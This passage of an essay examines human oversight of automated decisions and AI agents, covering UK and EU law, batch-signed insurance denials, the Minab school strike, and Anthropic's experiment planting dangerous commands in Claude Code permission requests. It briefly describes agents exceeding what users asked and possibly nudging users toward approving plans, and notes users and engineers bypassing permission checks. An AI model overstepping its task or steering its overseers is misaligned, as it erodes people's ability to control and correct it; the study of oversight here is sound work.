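The UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules* explains that anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The more a decision relies on profiling, the harder it is to call the human involvement meaningful, which is close to the reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

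The Act also appears to relax the earlier near-total ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects. An organisation that fails the test may therefore still be allowed to automate if it provides the required safeguards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in UK public bodies, says review must be "more than a token gesture" and should be timely and competent. An employee who signs hundreds of denials at once, as doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly did, would presumably not meet that standard. The UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

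The phrase "in the taking of the decision" suggests that the UK test, like Article 22, concerns single decisions, and that a manager's approval of a rule would not count. A minister could settle the point. Parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), let the Secretary of State specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. These rules, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, also apply the test when somebody reconsiders a decision, so sending an appeal back through the same software may not satisfy them.

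### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, since it regulates how companies build certain systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and credit. The company that provides such a system must design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can:

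- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a law. But it requires only that overseers be enabled to stay aware of the bias, and someone can know about it and still defer to the software. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the problem between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A provider can add an on-screen warning, but the employer decides how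 long a claims handler has for each case.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that companies can follow to show compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

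Article 14 covers learned rules only partly. The duty to make monitoring possible applies to the whole system, so it should help an overseer notice that a new rule is producing strange results. The power to override applies to particular situations. The article does not require a person to approve a candidate rule before activation, though a provider could choose to require approval as one of its oversight measures. The invented insurer's rule would probably fall outside the article, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not home-insurance claims.

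*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 AI agents and identified six interface features that regulators could require. One lets users set the conditions under which the agent must ask for approval. Another lets them inspect, correct and delete what the agent has inferred about them, with limits on how deeply a company can bury the option in its menus. Requiring this would bring the law closer to the rules themselves, by giving legal backing to the kind of editing that Claude Code already offers. But it would protect the people who use the software, which would not include an insurance customer whose claim is handled in the insurer's system.

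### Green's critique

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rested on an unexamined assumption that people can provide this oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and some require that officials' input be meaningful. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires. They follow bad advice and overrule good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably help.

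Green's other objection is more damaging to the case for a named person. A requirement for human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because the agency can say that an official always has the last word. If the algorithm then does harm, the agency and the algorithm's vendor can blame the official. The requirement does make someone answer for the decision, but that person did not choose the algorithm and had no realistic chance of correcting it.

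The survey is good evidence of what governments require. The claim about human ability rests on other researchers' experiments and may not hold for every task. The clinicians at Vanderbilt easily explained why the hospital should keep its suicide alert, but they were judging proposed rules in interviews, which is easier than spotting one bad recommendation during a busy shift. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

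### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people can blame a human operator who had little control over the failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. The plane's angle soon became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning returned. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion, although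 Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors.

The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were in a similar position in 1979. They had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so they relied on misleading readings and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers at first blamed human error in their headlines. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges.

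The operators did make mistakes in all three cases, and Elish does not deny it. The objection is that "human error" usually refers to the operator and seldom to the designers or managers who made the error likely. Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often such misplaced blame occurs, and the article deals with public blame in America, not legal liability. Blame can also fall on those responsible. When software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had worked out what went wrong.

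At the insurer, the handler who confirms denials is the likely crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when the system fails. The handler did not write the rule, may not know why it exists and has a target number of claims to finish. If a newspaper reports that a family with a flooded kitchen was denied, the handler's name will be on the denial letter.

### Making the right person answer

Supporters of named responsibility can accept most of this and reply that the wrong person is answering for the decision. Whoever answers for a rule should have had the evidence, enough time to read it and the power to refuse without being punished for the delay. The insurer's manager meets these conditions better than the handler. A rule that affects hundreds of people may need a second approver besides the manager, someone who did not ask for the rule. The handler would answer only for things within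 their control, such as ignoring a plumber's report in the file.

Green would go further and place the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For example, an agency that promised to have officials check every recommendation would have to show that officials can catch the algorithm's errors.

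This addresses the problem of blame better than a more strongly worded duty to pay attention, because it makes the people who choose the system defend that choice. It also resembles approving a rule more than approving an action, since the decision comes before any case and covers all of them. But a system that keeps learning may produce new rules every week, and no agency could hold a public consultation on each. The agency could instead seek approval for the process, including what kinds of rules the system may learn and who can activate them, and consult the public again if it wanted to go beyond those limits.

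Institutional review also doesn't help an individual customer with a claim, who still needs somebody to appeal to. Since so few customers appeal, an insurer that took responsibility seriously would respond to one successful appeal by rechecking every claim refused under the same rule.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing mostly children. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) of the Associated Press describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. A UN mission later reported 157 and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

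*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on an AI system, the Maven Smart System, to identify top-priority targets and help select weapons in this campaign. Maven combines data from many sources, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. The officials' statements do not establish what Maven contributed to the strike on the school.

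Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates the evidence, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI or anything else. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who said people were at fault. The two accounts are compatible if staff failed to update the data and then trusted the software's output.

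Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time, though heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot was apparently not decisive in choosing the target. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

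The Pentagon has released no findings. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in March that it was still investigating, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, although the Pentagon's report had been almost finished for months. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

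If Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike but may have had little chance of catching the mistake. Semafor reports that public information showed a school at the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target. A second reviewer with the same outdated file would probably have approved the strike too.

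Nine months later, the companies and a retired general have pointed to a human decision, but the Pentagon has not said publicly who made it or on what information. A separate Airwars investigation, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026), quotes a US military spokesperson as saying there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had involved AI. A person cannot properly answer for relying on a system if nobody recorded whether it was used.

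The insurer's manager can reopen 120 claims and pay most of those customers what they are owed. An honest account of Minab could lead to punishment, compensation and better procedures, but could not undo the deaths. When an action is irreversible, holding someone responsible afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for giving the approver current information and enough time to check it beforehand.

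## What happens when approval becomes routine

Even with current information and enough time, an approver may miss a bad item that arrives after several hundred harmless ones. The best direct measurement of how often this happens comes from Anthropic, which compared human approvers to auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

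Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode stopped 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The human figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked the same 137 commands and missed the same 110. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than auto mode blocked alone. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. Because testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, the testers would have been a poor backup.

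Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it did not, the people who reached their fiftieth request may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

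The early approval rate is arguably the more important figure. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many requests, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving everything. Others may not have understood the command or seen any reason to protect a computer that wasn't theirs.

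The testers had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a developer who approves the wrong deletion can lose a week's work. Experiments in which people search images for rare objects suggest that stakes help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately, but target frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. Developers working on their own projects would therefore probably stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but nobody knows how many more. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

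The experiment also tested only one kind of bad item. The substituted command was blatantly dangerous and unrelated to the agent's task, which presumably made it easy to catch for a program that compares actions with the user's request. Cases in which an agent goes further than its user wanted are harder to judge, and auto mode's launch version missed 17% of the real ones. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

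Anthropic designed the experiment and sells auto mode, the product that performed better in it. It did not report how many harmless requests the testers or auto mode refused in these sessions, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting the day after Anthropic published, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about defeating hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files.

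These limits seem too small to reverse the result, since people would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode. The experiment is strong evidence that people with little at stake approve most of the blatantly dangerous commands presented to them as routine requests, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who reviews changes to a live database one at a time.

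### Approval rates and standing permissions

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. The figure was 93% when Anthropic described the launch of auto mode. Anthropic treats the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of inattention. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous. One user refuses all 100, along with 200 harmless requests that seem unnecessary. Another refuses 300 requests at random. Both users approve 97% of requests, but the first catches all 100 dangerous ones and the second catches about three.

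More generally, let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − *b* × *c* − (1 − *b*) × *f*.

If 1% of requests are bad, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by one percentage point. A small change in how often users refuse harmless requests would hide that drop. To measure its approvers' catch rate, an organisation therefore has to know which requests were bad, as Anthropic did in its experiment by planting them.

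Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch, because a user can reject a sound plan out of preference, and sending it back takes only a sentence or two. Still, users could hardly reject so many plans without reading them, whereas they answer permission requests almost automatically. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a permission request may show a single line of code in the middle of a task the user has already agreed to.

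Many users avoid approval requests by granting permission in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands by hand, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Such broad permissions are common whichever group the percentages refer to. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of the people who wrote one, about a quarter of active users have a broad permission.

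A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Commands that run this way never produce a request, so the 97% approval rate excludes them and overstates how much of the agent's work people look at.

Some people in these settings also approve rules without much thought. Approval requests are meant to keep people in control, but they can lead people to give up control entirely. According to Anthropic, fatigue with the requests was pushing engineers at the company Gusto to bypass the checks.

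### Why approvers miss bad items

At least five things can make an approver miss a bad item, and Anthropic's experiment cannot separate them because it recorded only whether each tester approved.

The most familiar pattern is *habituation*, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps turning out to mean nothing. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can lead clinicians to dismiss alerts automatically, including ones that could prevent harm. The fall from 17% to 5% during the coding sessions fits this pattern.

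Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss targets, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005 by having people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes some of the effect to habit, because people who repeatedly answer "absent" start to give that answer faster, sometimes before they have found a target that is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting a target.

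Wandering attention may matter even more. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. It attributes most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. If that is right, a person can miss a bad item while looking straight at it.

Training does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though typical rates are lower.

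These experiments resemble approval more closely than the older research on vigilance, in which people waited for a brief signal such as a flash. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A permission request does too. But people in search experiments know what they are looking for, while nobody told Anthropic's testers to look for anything. Participants in Wolfe's experiment still found 70% of the targets at 1% prevalence, so rarity alone probably can't explain a catch rate of 13.6%.

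An approver may also read an item carefully, have doubts and still defer to the system. Each decision to defer can be reasonable. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a developer feels uneasy about 80% of dangerous commands and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, the developer will feel uneasy about 80 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones. Someone who learns to ignore the feeling will be right in more than 98% of these cases, but will approve every dangerous command. As the system becomes more reliable, this policy will look even better to the approver.

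Time pressure can stop a willing approver from checking. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report the account of Debby Day, who spent nearly 15 years reviewing cases for the US health insurer Cigna. Nurses there could approve payment, but cases they wanted to deny went to a doctor. Day said the nurses' files increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials. In one file, which Day corrected, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Checking took time, though, and Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent. In late 2020, Day said, her bosses warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. She also said some colleagues denied requests quickly to keep up. This is one former employee's account, but it describes an incentive problem. Cigna could easily count closed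 cases, and the time Day spent catching errors made her look slow.

The last factor is what happens if the approver does nothing, or does whatever is easiest. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a specialist hospital whose software flagged doubtful prescriptions at three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged and warnings stopped 54.2%, but reminders, which doctors could pass over, stopped only 517 of 52,146, or about 1%. Some of this gap reflects how serious the problems were, because the hospital had downgraded certain types to reminders.

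### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Clinical alerts provide a much longer record of people facing routine interruptions. They differ from permission requests in that an alert appears after the clinician has already decided what to do, whereas a permission request lets a person reject an action that a coding agent has proposed. In both cases, the person can end the interruption with a click, and most previous interruptions were unnecessary.

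Clinicians override most alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In the Vanderbilt data from Liu and colleagues, one alert about unfinished medication lists accounted for a fifth of the nearly three million alerts, and staff accepted it 2% of the time.

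Many of these overrides were correct. The December 2025 review describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which a later review judged clinically insignificant. A clinician could have rightly dismissed about 44 of the 48, and the danger was in dismissing the other four too. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most alerts in one system were correct in general, but many did not matter for the particular patient.

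Some alerts appear by mistake, so overriding them is the only sensible response. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to remind hospital doctors to check which medicines a new patient takes at home. It also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the patient's record.

The clearest sign that clinicians can remain selective comes from alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% otherwise (37 of 949, calculated from the study's numbers). They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than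 for those with moderately slow metabolism (39%). Clinicians were evidently considering the individual patient, although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe to continue.

The override rate for these alerts also did not rise steadily. It was 40% in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. One likely reason is that the alerts were rare, with fewer than 2,400 in five years, so clinicians had little chance to get used to them. But rates differed greatly between specialties, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology, and other differences between hospitals could explain the contrast with Vanderbilt.

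Stated reasons are less informative than these patterns. In the kidney study, doctors most often said they overrode an alert because they would repeat the blood-pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Each is a good reason if the doctor follows through, but a doctor in a hurry can choose one from a list without meaning it. These studies give no dependable figure for the share of overrides that were justified, but a high override rate can result from poor alerts as easily as from inattention.

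### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Cigna designed a claims process that made doctors' approval a formality, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The process, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnosis on the claim. If the pair is not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs, the software sends the claim to one of the company's doctors for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

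Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, saying the test was not medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients would have got that far, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% would appeal.

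In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna replied that the investigation had misrepresented a simple tool for paying doctors faster. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures. The check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and a doctor who used the wrong code can correct it and resubmit the claim. Cigna also says its medical directors do review claims with mismatched codes.

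The 94% is consistent with the 300,000 denials if there were about five million claims, 6% of which were denied. It does not address the complaint about the doctors, because they see only the claims that the software has already marked for denial. If the records are accurate, the doctors could not have checked for exceptions such as van Terheyden's in 1.2 seconds. That speed alone does not prove that the denials were wrong, because the software can be right without a doctor's help if the list is medically sound and the codes are accurate.

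Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied this promise. The judge rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plans do not allow an algorithm to decide merely because a medical director "pushes the button". He also observed that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

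The ruling only decided which claims could go forward, and for that purpose the judge had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true. Three of the six original plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that their cases had not gone through the process. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine medical necessity but denied that it is an "algorithm". In ordinary computing terms, comparing codes with a list is an algorithm, though it doesn't need AI.

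The case is still some way from a decision. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed on 24 August, names two remaining plaintiffs. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties were sharing witnesses with a similar class action in Connecticut. Under their proposed schedule, arguments on whether the California case can proceed as a class action would finish in March 2027.

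### From approving actions to approving rules

Cigna approved a rule each time it added a procedure to the PxDx list, and it gave those decisions much more thought than the denials that followed. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that Cigna would deny more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, and noted that the change would create "a negative customer experience". This was a kind of impact check, although it mostly measured money and people had written the list themselves. Cigna added the test. Its approvers evidently knew what the rule would do, so closer attention would have changed the outcome only if they had also asked which patients needed the test.

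People are usually asked to approve rules less often than actions, which should weaken habituation. Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, had generated fewer than one learned rule per repository on average, so a person approving its rules would rarely see one. A candidate rule also resembles a plan more than a permission request, and Claude Code users often reject plans. These are reasons to expect people to review rules more attentively, but we can't tell from them how many bad rules people would notice.

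Bad rules can also be harder to recognise than dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers missed most of the obviously dangerous commands, whereas the insurer's rule about water damage looks sensible until somebody thinks of burst mains or hard frosts. If a system drafts 50 rules a week and nearly all prove harmless, its approver will be in much the same position as a developer answering permission requests.

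A mistake about a rule is also harder to catch later if nobody reviews the actions. Suppose the insurer's manager misses the flaw in the denial rule, but handlers still confirm each refusal. Even if a handler has only a 5% chance of objecting to any one claim, the chance of no objection in the first 40 claims is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. Somebody would probably object within a month, and the manager could then look at the rule again. This assumes that the handlers judge independently. If they all believe that new customers invent leaks, 40 handlers may be no better than one. It also assumes that someone passes the objection on, which is very unlikely if refusals are signed in batches at Cigna's speed.

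Nobody appears to have measured how often people catch bad learned rules by mixing known bad rules with good ones and asking the people responsible to approve them. Nor does anyone seem to have measured how an impact check affects that rate. The check might draw managers' attention to the 12 claims that contradict the insurer's rule, or managers might stop opening it after a long run of clean results. An experiment could compare managers who see the check with managers who don't, using rules for their own department and varying how many good rules come before the bad one. It would need a lot of managers, since each can review only a few rules a week. That may be why the measurements so far come from coding agents, where one person can answer 50 requests in a session.

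## Whether approval can be kept from becoming routine

Designers have proposed several ways to keep approvers attentive. In controlled tests on people judging AI output, researchers have tried asking fewer questions and making people think before they decide. The evidence for changing how requests look comes from computer security, and the evidence on second approvers from nursing. Airports plant false threats in luggage images to keep screeners attentive, but AI researchers have so far used planted errors only to measure attention. Nobody appears to have tested whether expiry dates make approvers more careful.

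### Asking less often

At Vanderbilt, where staff dismissed most of their alerts, clinicians set out to remove the useless ones. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme that ran for two rounds of about three months in 2020. Each participant chose an alert, looked at when it appeared and why colleagues dismissed it, checked the medical evidence, and then repaired the alert, narrowed it or switched it off. The most successful participants won gift cards and a "golden mouse" trophy.

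Before the programme, 419 alerts appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted 1.5% of them. The 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off 10. McCoy and colleagues estimated that this removed about 71,000 appearances a week, or roughly 15%. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of those appearances. Without it, the reduction would have been about 6%, so a hospital with no such alert should expect a smaller gain.

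The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20 on it. Liu and colleagues warn that hospitals have to repeat such reviews, and that further improvements take much more work once reviewers have made the easy ones. McCoy and colleagues don't report how often staff accepted alerts after the programme. Clinicians had fewer interruptions, but nobody knows whether they paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

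Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this with a simulated AI assistant, and the result was discouraging. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised the assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The day's tasks required 11 of its 18 actions. The other seven went further, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of participants decided on every action. A second decided only on the 10 actions that a model had passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third began by writing standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

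| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Write own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action individually. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected, but Yan did not test this.

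The comparison has weaknesses. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, and although they did worse than the model-screened group, the difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions. Every rule-writer who was asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they get fewer requests.

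Even the rule-writers stopped a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants had an easier job, since more than a third of the actions were bad and each request described the action's effects in plain language. Coding agents' requests are often less clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 of which involved approval requests that did not make an action's effects clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Making requests clearer may therefore help as much as reducing their number.

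Asking less often also lets more actions go ahead unreviewed, but it may still stop more of the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If it asks about all 100, a tired reviewer might catch 30% of the dangerous ones, or three. If it asks only about the 20 that look riskiest, and these include eight of the dangerous ones, a fresher reviewer who catches 60% will stop about five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and also finds that the safest policy is to ask about only some actions. It did not test real reviewers, and Yan's result is a reason to doubt that the catch rate would rise from 30% to 60%.

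### Asking about plans and rules

An agent can also combine many small requests into a larger one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope of a task before starting it. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and a far smaller share of permission requests, but no experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of approval on the same work. Part of the difference may come from what reviewers can see. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give them the most information.

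A larger approval request gets more attention but is harder to judge. With an hour to spare, an insurance manager could spend one minute on each of 60 denials or 10 minutes on each of six rules. If each rule is used to decide 480 claims in its first year, it gets 10 times as much attention as a denial but affects 480 times as many claims. To judge a rule, the manager also has to imagine claims that nobody has filed yet.

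Approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still do more than the task required. The agent usually writes the plan too, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents might subtly nudge users towards approval. An organisation that approves plans therefore still needs to check the agent's actions against them, and an automated reviewer is suited to this.

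### Making the approver think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing an interface so that people have to think about a decision before they can accept the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it.

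When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Forcing reduced this to 48% and raised the share of correct answers from 8% to 27%. But people who worked without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, forcing made no measurable difference.

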